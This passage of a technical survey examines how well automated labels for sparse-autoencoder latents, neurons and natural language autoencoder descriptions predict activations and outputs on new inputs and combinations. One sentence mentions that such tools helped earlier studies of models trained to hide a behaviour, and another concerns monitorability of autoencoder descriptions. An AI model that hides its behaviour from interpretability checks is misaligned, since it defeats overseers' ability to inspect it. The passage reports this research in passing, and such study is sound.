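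Labels still help without these shortcuts. For 49 latents, Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts, but the latents ranked in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73). The excerpts therefore seem to inflate scores, though the windows also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap. Chen found no clear evidence that the shortcuts change which latents score best.

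### How much the procedure moves the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a latent keeps its score when some arbitrary part of the procedure changes. They varied the random draw of excerpts, the source of the text, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels, one at a time. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. Values above 0.75 are good by the usual convention, and values below 0.5 are poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B, a larger language model:

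| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly affected its simulation score, but drawing new excerpts changed the scores so much that the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as they would by chance. A fourth measure, taken from FADE, checks whether strong activations are exclusive to the labelled concept. It was just as unstable across draws.

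Averages hide how much the scores of individual latents vary between sources of text. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different sources. Some of the variation in individual scores may be legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should score higher on code than on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

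Chen's data look more encouraging, since the variation between excerpts was small enough for two rankings of the 49 latents to correlate at about 0.9. The difference may be that Chen kept the labels fixed, whereas a new draw in the other study can also change the label. Either way, anyone testing combinations on "the ten best-labelled latents" should first check that another draw would select roughly the same ten.

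### Second meanings

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) hold that a dictionary's latents should be atomic, interpretable units, matching concepts one to one. They argue that common scores can miss violations of this standard. Suppose a latent activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, but its label mentions only Socrates. A random set of test excerpts will probably contain neither. Predicting "inactive" for every excerpt is then correct, so the label gets a perfect yes-or-no score despite omitting Los Angeles.

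Their alternative, DAME, uses sets of three excerpts, one from each of the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range. A language model ranks the three by activation using only the label, and guessing succeeds one time in six. Zhang and Wang tested the method on 80 artificial latents by swapping the strong and middling triggers in each label. DAME scored the correct label above the swapped one for all 80 latents. Predicting activations on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22.

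They then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs. The quarter of latents with the largest average share of total activation did worse than the rest, with 61.8% of orderings exactly right compared with 64.1%. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not show it. But errors in these labels would be serious, since the latents account for much of what the SAE represents on each input.

DAME would probably expose the Los Angeles problem, because mentions of the city would appear among the stronger activations. It is less suited to catching the blue boats, because the latent is inactive on them and they would fall in the low group with a vast number of other excerpts. Sampling by activation strength tests whether a label leaves out something that activates the latent. To find combinations that the label wrongly includes, the experimenter has to look for inputs that fit the label.

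### From activation to output

A label can predict every activation correctly without explaining what the activation does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" fits both roles, but they would lead to different predictions about the model's output.

Ablation scores give some idea of how much the explanations leave out. The formulas that Oikarinen and Weng fitted to ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 but an average ablation score of only 0.07, barely better than replacing each neuron with a constant. In language models, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports little causal effect even for the labels that GPT-4 scored highest.

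A high score also does not show that the model uses the unit. Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs received good automated scores even when the underlying language models had random weights. Bills and colleagues deliberately raised scores by repeatedly labelling a direction in activation space and then adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations. In one layer, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure produces directions that are easy to label, but it does not check what they contribute to the model's output.

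Conversely, a latent with a poor score may have a clear effect. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, because the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues therefore also scored labels by intervention. They activated a latent artificially while the model wrote, and measured how much the resulting text helped another model predict the label. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores.

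Zhang and Wang describe two latents in Pythia-160M whose labels would suggest different roles. One activates on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations changed its outputs in nearly the same way (the two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94). Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A dictionary could similarly split "colour" into one latent for each kind of context in which colours occur. Each latent could have an accurate, high-scoring label, but perhaps none of them would activate in a new context. Someone relying on those labels would then wrongly predict that the model does not represent colour there.

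## Labels that hold on the examined data and fail on new inputs

This problem predates automated labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a 2018 language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They took neurons from the last layer and found the ten sentences in each collection of text that activated them most. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A label based on only one of these collections would have been convincing but wrong for the other two.

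Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, two of them samples of Wikipedia, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that the model uses a neuron as a unit.

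Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the geometry of BERT's vector space. Each dataset occupies a different region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. A global concept becomes more common along a direction throughout the space, while a dataset-level concept does so only in one dataset's region. Word counts suggest that global concepts are much rarer. For 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs, a common word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction within a single dataset. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, though this is still far more than expected by chance.

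### Sentences written to fit the label

Labels for BERT's neurons failed on new domains. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests labels mainly on generated examples. The researchers sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and checked each label in two ways. First, they tested whether the neuron activates on what the label covers, using 20 words or phrases that GPT-3.5 listed as fitting the label and a sentence it wrote around each. Second, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the label.

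The neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and 50% of the inputs that activated them fit the labels. The F1 score, which combines these figures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. Within this high-scoring group, labels with higher simulation scores did no better (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). Any activation above zero counted, so some errors may involve weak activations that barely affect a simulation score.

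For the causal test, the researchers ran the model on one input while giving some neurons the activations they had on another. If those neurons represent years, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2001 when they have their activations from "The year after 2000 is". The researchers grouped GPT-4's labels by concept, such as numbers, verbs or places, and compared the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for a concept with neurons picked at random. On most tasks, choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random, and only the labels for numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations followed the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the layer did contain the information that the labels had not helped to locate.

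### Four causes of failure

The errors in that study illustrate four different problems:

- **The label is too broad.** The unit activates on only some of the things the label covers. In the test sentences, a neuron labelled "reflexive pronouns" activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".
- **The label is too narrow.** It leaves out closely related things. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was about as active on "drastic" and "major" ones.
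- **The unit has several meanings.** The label covers one of them, as with the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles. Most of the activating inputs that did not fit their labels were of this kind.
- **The unit's meaning depends on what else is present.** A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on days that followed the word "on", but not on days without it. It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on".

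Withheld combinations are most useful for showing that a neuron's activation depends on context. Suppose a neuron is labelled "days of the week", and the observed phrases include "on Wednesday" and "by Friday" but not "by Wednesday". Someone who trusted the label would expect the neuron to activate on "by Wednesday", but it would not.

New input combinations can also show which of two labels is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical translation data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The labels "doctor" and "male" fit its activations equally well, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish the labels, because only one of them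 applies to each person.

Labels that are too broad or too narrow often fail on familiar combinations as well. Scoring the label on all the observed phrases will reveal the error if "herself" and "drastic" are among the concepts under test, but if they aren't, recombining the other concepts will never produce them. Second meanings are hard to find for the same reason, since recombining Greek philosophers with other topics never brings up Los Angeles. Finding them requires a wide search of text or a new domain.

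Testing on a new domain is also necessary when a condition never varies in the examined data. The "living room" latent responded to the phrase only in English, and testing new combinations of English phrases could not have revealed this. Lee and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not generalise to web text. Whether an input belongs to a new domain or is just a new combination depends on what the account already covers. If the account already includes French as a concept, based on other French phrases, then "living room" in French is an ordinary withheld combination.

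### Answerability in Gemma 2

A larger test across domains comes from Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They looked for latents in Google's Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from ones it can't. Their SAEs had about 131,000 latents each, and they used five datasets:

- SQuAD has questions about a passage, which may or may not contain the answer.
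- IDK has questions in the same style.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- The equation set asks for a result such as n / v, when the prompt gives the values of both variables or of only one.
- The celebrity set asks for the age of a well-known actor or of a person with an invented name.

Heindrich and colleagues selected latents on 2,000 SQuAD questions. On other SQuAD questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate, and linear probes on the raw activations were about 90% accurate. The probes had an advantage because they fit a weight to every dimension of the activation vector, while a one-latent classifier fits only a scale and an offset.

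Neither method was reliably better on the other datasets. At layer 31, the probe and several latents did well on equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. The latents did badly on BoolQ, but some did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. Performance was generally worse at layer 20. The probe's results on new datasets also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD questions it was trained on. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways did not worsen either method's results, so sensitivity to phrasing probably doesn't explain the uneven results on other datasets.

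When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy, but it was often not one they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several latents helped on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. "Unanswerable question" would therefore have been too broad a label for many of the best SQuAD latents. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAEs' training objective and feature splitting are responsible. The model may also have no single feature for answerability, since an undefined variable and an unfamiliar name are very different reasons for not knowing something.

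### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A natural language autoencoder replaces the short label with a paragraph about one activation vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of a language model. One copy, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector h in English. The other, the reconstructor, produces a vector ĥ from that description alone. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², and for three Claude models the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance.

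Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this objective rewards a description for picking out the right activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description claiming that the activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

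The argument is conceptual, but it draws on an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. It worsened more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the text than unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. They conclude that the reconstructor partly distinguishes true claims from false. Šekrst and Geld think it responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that true claims matter most because they are usually the closest. They cite as support that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

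In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The autoencoder's reconstructor turned each description back into a vector, which was compared with the real activation. The original description produced a closer vector than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with a single claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47 to 73%). Such changes increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

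This comparison assumes that the original descriptions are true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. A language model checked descriptions from four released autoencoders against the source text and classed 76 to 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted, with the highest figure for the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. If a claim was false before it was altered, there is no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction, so 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's ability to recognise true claims. However, the check would count a correct claim about the plans of the model being described as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

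The same descriptions identified their texts well enough that a language model reading only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas their rate had stayed flat in the original study.

A true and informative description can receive no reward if it doesn't reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description is "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain point in opposite directions. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

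Denamganaï changed the descriptions and kept the activations, and Lek and colleagues used held-out text, so these experiments did not test new combinations or new domains. The descriptions can therefore be wrong even about the inputs the verbaliser wrote them for.

### Crediting a description for its predictions

Šekrst and Geld propose crediting a description in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first represents Texas. The researchers ran a check that a wrong explanation could have failed. They replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation implied.

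One suggested test for autoencoders is to edit the part of a description that states what the activation does, then reconstruct a vector from both the original and the edited description. If the two vectors are the same, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that part. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited description implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme that the model was about to end on "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, the steering succeeded about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words identified a state that affects the output, but not that this confirms everything in the description.

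*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations by counterfactual predictions, editing prompts instead of activations. The test gives a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asks how likely the edit is to change the studied model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The inputs are generated variants of mostly real prompts. Many edits change one element and keep the rest, so they are closer to new combinations than to new domains, but they were not withheld from the tools' training data.

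Opus 4.8 predicted no better with access to a natural language autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Labelled SAE latents did not help either, nor did activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The result was the same for both target models and with predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited element and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

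This test is hard because the conversation already reveals a lot and Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model. But it measures whether a label does what it should, which is to improve predictions on new combinations. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a particular behaviour.

### Labels with a stated range

A defender of these labels could reply that a label need only hold for a stated range of inputs. The error rates in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also depend on the chosen set of inputs, and a dataset-level concept in BERT is a real pattern that holds over a limited range of inputs.

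Limiting a label to a stated range works well for the "living room" latent. Adding "in English" to its label corrects the known error, and anyone can tell whether a new sentence is in range. This approach is less convincing for answerability. The SQuAD latents did badly on BoolQ, which also asks questions about passages, but several did well on equations, which look nothing like SQuAD. Nobody could have stated that range without testing it, and it helps little in predicting results on a sixth dataset.

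A BERT neuron's label may be wrong even on the dataset it is restricted to. The label "song meanings, in Quora questions" for neuron 221 is based on the ten sentences, out of 164,246, that activated the neuron most, and random directions gave equally clear patterns. The most isolated 1% of Quora sentences supplied 48% of all top activations, so the label may describe unusual questions more than the neuron's behaviour on ordinary ones.

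GPT-4's neuron labels failed on plain English sentences that fit their wording. Any reasonable range of inputs would include those sentences, so restricting the range would not save the labels. The range is also hard to determine from the wording. Over 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Restricting the range also can't make a false claim in an autoencoder's description true, because the description is about a single activation.

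A researcher could protect a label from failures on withheld combinations by restricting it to the observed ones, but this gives up the predictions the test is meant to measure. For example, a label that covers ten colours and ten objects would normally apply to all 100 pairs. If the researcher restricts it to the 80 observed pairs, it makes no predictions for the other 20, just like a lookup table.

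## Whether features add up in real language models

If features combine by addition, a language model's activations for "yellow shovel" should contain its representation of "shovel" plus that of yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on existing SAEs in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. When a model processes "shovel" after "yellow", its attention layers, which move information between tokens, can add the colour to the noun's activation vector. The latents active on the noun should then be the union of those for "shovel" alone and some for yellow, a property Bolik and colleagues call union consistency.

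### The lost-latent rate

The lost-latent rate is the share of the noun's latents that stop being active once adjectives precede it:

R = |S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

S₀ is the set of latents active on the bare noun, Sₖ is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives, and S₀ \ Sₖ is the set of latents in S₀ but not in Sₖ. In an invented example, "shovel" activates {tool, digging, garden, metal, handle} and "yellow shovel" activates {tool, digging, metal, yellow}. Two of the five original latents, garden and handle, are no longer active, so the rate is 40%. The new latent for yellow doesn't affect the rate.

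Bolik and colleagues used 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a noun and gaining up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. They tested five versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

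Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's latents disappeared. The share was higher in deeper layers, where it levelled off near 50% for a single adjective. It rose by roughly another 20 points as the number of adjectives grew to five. The first adjective usually removed more latents than any later one.

SAEs can pass this kind of check in principle. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions. They compared the latents for a pair of features with the union of the latents for each feature alone. In wide enough SAEs, the two sets were nearly the same, even when the directions came from a real Gemma SAE.

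The toy test was easier than the real one. Training inputs contained a fifth of all features on average, but test inputs contained only one or two, which left little room for interference. Passing the test also doesn't show that an SAE's latents match features. An SAE with the same latents active on every input would get a perfect score, and Bolik and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the high scores of some very narrow SAEs.

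### Why the noun's latents vanish

Before it applies a threshold, an SAE computes eᵢ·x + cᵢ for each latent. Bolik and colleagues interpret a clearly negative value as suppression, and a value near zero as the vector no longer pointing in the latent's direction. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had values near zero on the noun, and few had negative values. The larger Gemma models and Llama gave broadly similar results, but in Mistral nearly all the values were negative, and GPT-2 small had no clear pattern. The boundary between negative and near-zero values was each latent's learned threshold for Gemma and a fixed 0.1 for the other models, which may account for some of the difference.

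The lost-latent rate also doesn't measure activation strength, so a latent that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as much as a strongly active one that disappears.

The model may have used some of the lost information in earlier layers and then dropped it. To check this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. That leaves about 40% unexplained in the middle layers, and a larger share in the early and late layers.

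Interference could also turn latents off, if the direction for yellow points partly away from the direction of a latent for shovels. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random combinations of latent directions to the noun's vector, each scaled to that vector's length. In Gemma, positive combinations removed about as large a share of latents as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers, but fewer in late layers, where real adjectives removed the most. So interference probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the pattern across layers. The simulation also added up to 2,000 directions, far more than one adjective is likely to contribute.

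In absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one. For example, "garden tool" might turn off because "yellow garden tool" has turned on. The Gemma SAEs have a Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together so that general latents survive. They lost latents much as the other SAEs did, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause of the losses. But the Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma and the others were all for different models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the model.

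A top-k SAE has a fixed number of active latents per token. If "yellow" requires new latents, each one displaces an old one, so the SAE can't pass the test. This applies to the GPT-2 SAEs but not to Gemma's, where the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

The expectation may also be too strict, because some latents active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" may represent a noun directly after an article, and those should turn off when "yellow" comes between the two. That would fit the large effect of the first adjective. Testing a neutral change such as "Here is a shovel" would show how many latents turn off when the sentence changes but no adjective is added.

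Bolik and colleagues measured which latents were active, but not what the models then wrote. Half of a noun's latents could stop being active, and the model could still answer every question about yellow shovels the way an additive account predicts.

### Latents that decompose further

A latent can become inactive while its direction remains in the activation vector. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square". When the input is a blue square, perhaps only the "blue square" latent is active, because the sparsity penalty favours composed latents. The lost-latent rate for "square" is then 100%, even if the "blue square" direction is exactly the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

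In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are sums of other features. They used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. The original SAE was trained on GPT-2 small and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. Leask and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

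The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which supports the idea that large dictionaries contain combinations of entries in small ones. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will ever find a unique set of atomic units, whereas Peng and colleagues predict from their atomic-feature theory that large enough SAEs recover the broad features again.

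The decompositions account for only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. Some parts look more like associations than components, such as Californian cities as a part of the Android operating system. The same parts can also fit more than one whole, since "famous German scientist" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein. Predicting a new combination requires going from the parts to the whole, which taking known latents apart doesn't test.

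### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure of how well parts predict a whole representation. It needs no SAE. The evaluator specifies how each input divides into parts, and chooses a rule * for combining vectors and a distance δ. An optimiser then finds one vector for each part, so that the combined vectors are as close as possible to the model's real ones. For a phrase made of words a and b, the tree reconstruction error is

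δ(r(ab), vₐ * v_b)

where r(ab) is the model's vector for the phrase, and vₐ and v_b are the fitted vectors. Longer inputs combine step by step along a tree, which gives the measure its name.

The four scores from the "red boat" example can be treated as vectors with one entry each. If the parts are combined by addition and distance is measured by squared error, the best fit to all four scores spreads the interaction of −1.7 evenly and misses each score by 1.7 ÷ 4 = 0.425. The prediction made without "red boat" missed by the full 1.7. A low tree reconstruction error can therefore make an additive account look better than it would on new phrases. To test withheld combinations, the evaluator has to fit the part vectors without them.

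Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word English phrases, again using addition as the combining rule. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.34). *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the measure to language models by taking the vectors for the parts from the model and fitting the combining rule instead.

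The rule has to be restricted in advance. If it can be any function, and no two inputs divide into the same parts, some rule achieves zero error by looking up the correct vector for each input.

Andreas also found that a low error isn't necessary for generalisation. In a game, one network described a pair of coloured shapes to another in a short code, and a third of the possible pairs were withheld from training. Networks with lower errors lost less performance on the withheld pairs (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to do worse overall. Some sent the same message every time, which is trivially compositional. Two codes with quite different errors (4.30 and 2.96) led to almost the same reward on withheld pairs (0.61 and 0.59).

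### Which colour goes with which shape

Addition couldn't serve as the rule in that game, because it discards the information about which colour belongs to which shape. Any unordered set of features has this limit. "Red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" contain the same four concepts, and the sum

v_red + v_blue + v_square + v_circle

is the same for both. An account based on this sum has to predict the same answer to "What colour is the square?" in both cases. Binding is the linking of features to the right object. A model can partly avoid the problem by representing the objects on different tokens, but *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models also represent several entities on a single token.

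Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which a network could bind features. It could multiply the second object's vector y by a fixed matrix A before adding it to the first object's vector x:

r = x + Ay

The two scenes then become

v_red + v_square + A(v_blue + v_circle)

v_blue + v_square + A(v_red + v_circle)

and these differ unless A leaves v_red − v_blue unchanged. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn two latents for red, one along v_red and one along Av_red. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. With them, a set of active latents can distinguish the scenes, and the account can remain additive. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) similarly uses concepts that pair a word with a syntactic position, such as "see" as the verb.

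However, the dictionary does not connect its two latents for red. If red has occurred only in the first position, the dictionary has no latent for red in the second. Someone who knew the matrix A could calculate the missing direction as Av_red, so an account of binding needs A as well as the latents.

Other mechanisms would be harder to find with an SAE. A network could represent a pair of features, x and y, by multiplying every entry of x by every entry of y and compressing the resulting table, the outer product xyᵀ, into a single vector. Each pair then has its own direction, which gives m² directions for m features. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a pair such as "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to learn its direction. If the experimenter withholds the pair altogether, the SAE has no examples to learn from.

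A network could also link "red" and "square" by giving both the same arbitrary tag, much as a database links records with an ID number. Only the match matters, so a tag has no meaning of its own for a label to describe. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test for such tags. The prompt lists two entities, each with an attribute, then asks about one of them. The researchers subtract the average vector for questions about the first entity and add the average for questions about the second. If the model uses tags, it should then give the other entity's attribute. The averages come from half of the entities and the test uses the other half, so the tag hypothesis has to predict answers about new entities.

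Tags may be only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models retrieve bound entities using several signals at once, including one for position. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that their survey's arguments about SAEs are mostly conjectures about idealised networks.

### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Instead of giving each combination its own latent, a dictionary can include terms for pairs. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of latent activations to an SAE's decoder. Without the similar terms for triples, the reconstruction is

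x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ

Latents for "star" and "coffee" can then jointly add a direction for Starbucks that neither contributes alone. Storing a separate dᵢⱼ for every pair would require a huge lookup table, since 10,000 latents form about 50 million pairs. Koromilas and colleagues instead calculate each dᵢⱼ from a short list of numbers for each latent. This gives a direction even to pairs that never occurred in training, which the pair-specific term f₁₂ of Lippl and Stachenfeld does not.

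Across four language models, classifiers built on these latents had F1 scores about 8% higher on average than classifiers built on ordinary SAEs. Interaction strength was almost unrelated to how often the two latents occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the new terms don't simply record frequent pairs. But reconstruction was only about as good as with ordinary SAEs, so the evidence that activations need such terms is limited. Better classification also doesn't show that the calculated direction for an unseen pair is correct.

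Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks use the same activations to encode both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". On OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin trained an SAE together with a component that has both linear terms and products of latents. The reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than for an SAE alone.

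Most of the improvement seems to come from the linear terms, which made up 95.5% of the correction in an earlier version that trained the SAE first. These terms have the form Σ fᵢwᵢ, so an ordinary decoder could include them by replacing each dᵢ with dᵢ + wᵢ. Gains from them are therefore not evidence that features interact, and may come from differences in training.

Claflin's more direct evidence is an experiment with text that was formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. Claflin trained a second SAE on the interaction component and picked one of its 7,500 latents, which responded strongly to the differences between the four kinds of text. Changing this latent's activation shifted the model's scores for four matching groups of words, and the shifts were not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This is weak support for a general theory because it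 comes from one selected latent in one model. Claflin also found such latents hard to interpret, because they often activated most strongly on punctuation or words like "that".

### Adding up effects on the output

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of latents on a model's output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed random subsets of them from the activation vector, and ran the rest of the model. They fitted an additive formula, with one effect per latent, to the outputs from 256 subsets, then used it to predict the outputs for 128 others. The experiments covered six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

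Their measure, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in output that the best additive formula leaves unexplained. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 3.4 with both. The interaction is 3.4 − 1 − 2 = 0.4. The best additive formula misses each output by 0.1, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The variance of the four outputs is 1.58, so SAR₁ is 0.01 / 1.58, or about 0.6%.

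Additivity held well in these experiments. Across the 18 pairings of model and behaviour, the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs averaged 0.978 on the withheld subsets. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the correlation in all 18, to an average of 0.996. When Ma and colleagues replaced the latents' directions with random rotations that had the same sum, the effects were less additive in every case. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, for example, the median SAR₁ rose from 0.022 to 0.120.

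Additivity was much weaker when Ma and colleagues steered a model with combinations of latent directions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The additive formula had a rank correlation of 0.587, and adding pair terms raised it to 0.779.

The high correlations are compatible with the vanishing latents because Bolik and colleagues changed the text and recorded which latents were active, while Ma and colleagues kept the text fixed and removed latents that were already active. To predict the model's output on "yellow shovel", one has to predict the latents from the words and then the output from the latents. So far, the evidence for additivity is better for the second step. Even for that step, Ma and colleagues fitted a new formula to the model's outputs for every prompt. A formula fitted on "yellow car" would work for "yellow shovel" only if the shared latents had the same effects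 in both.

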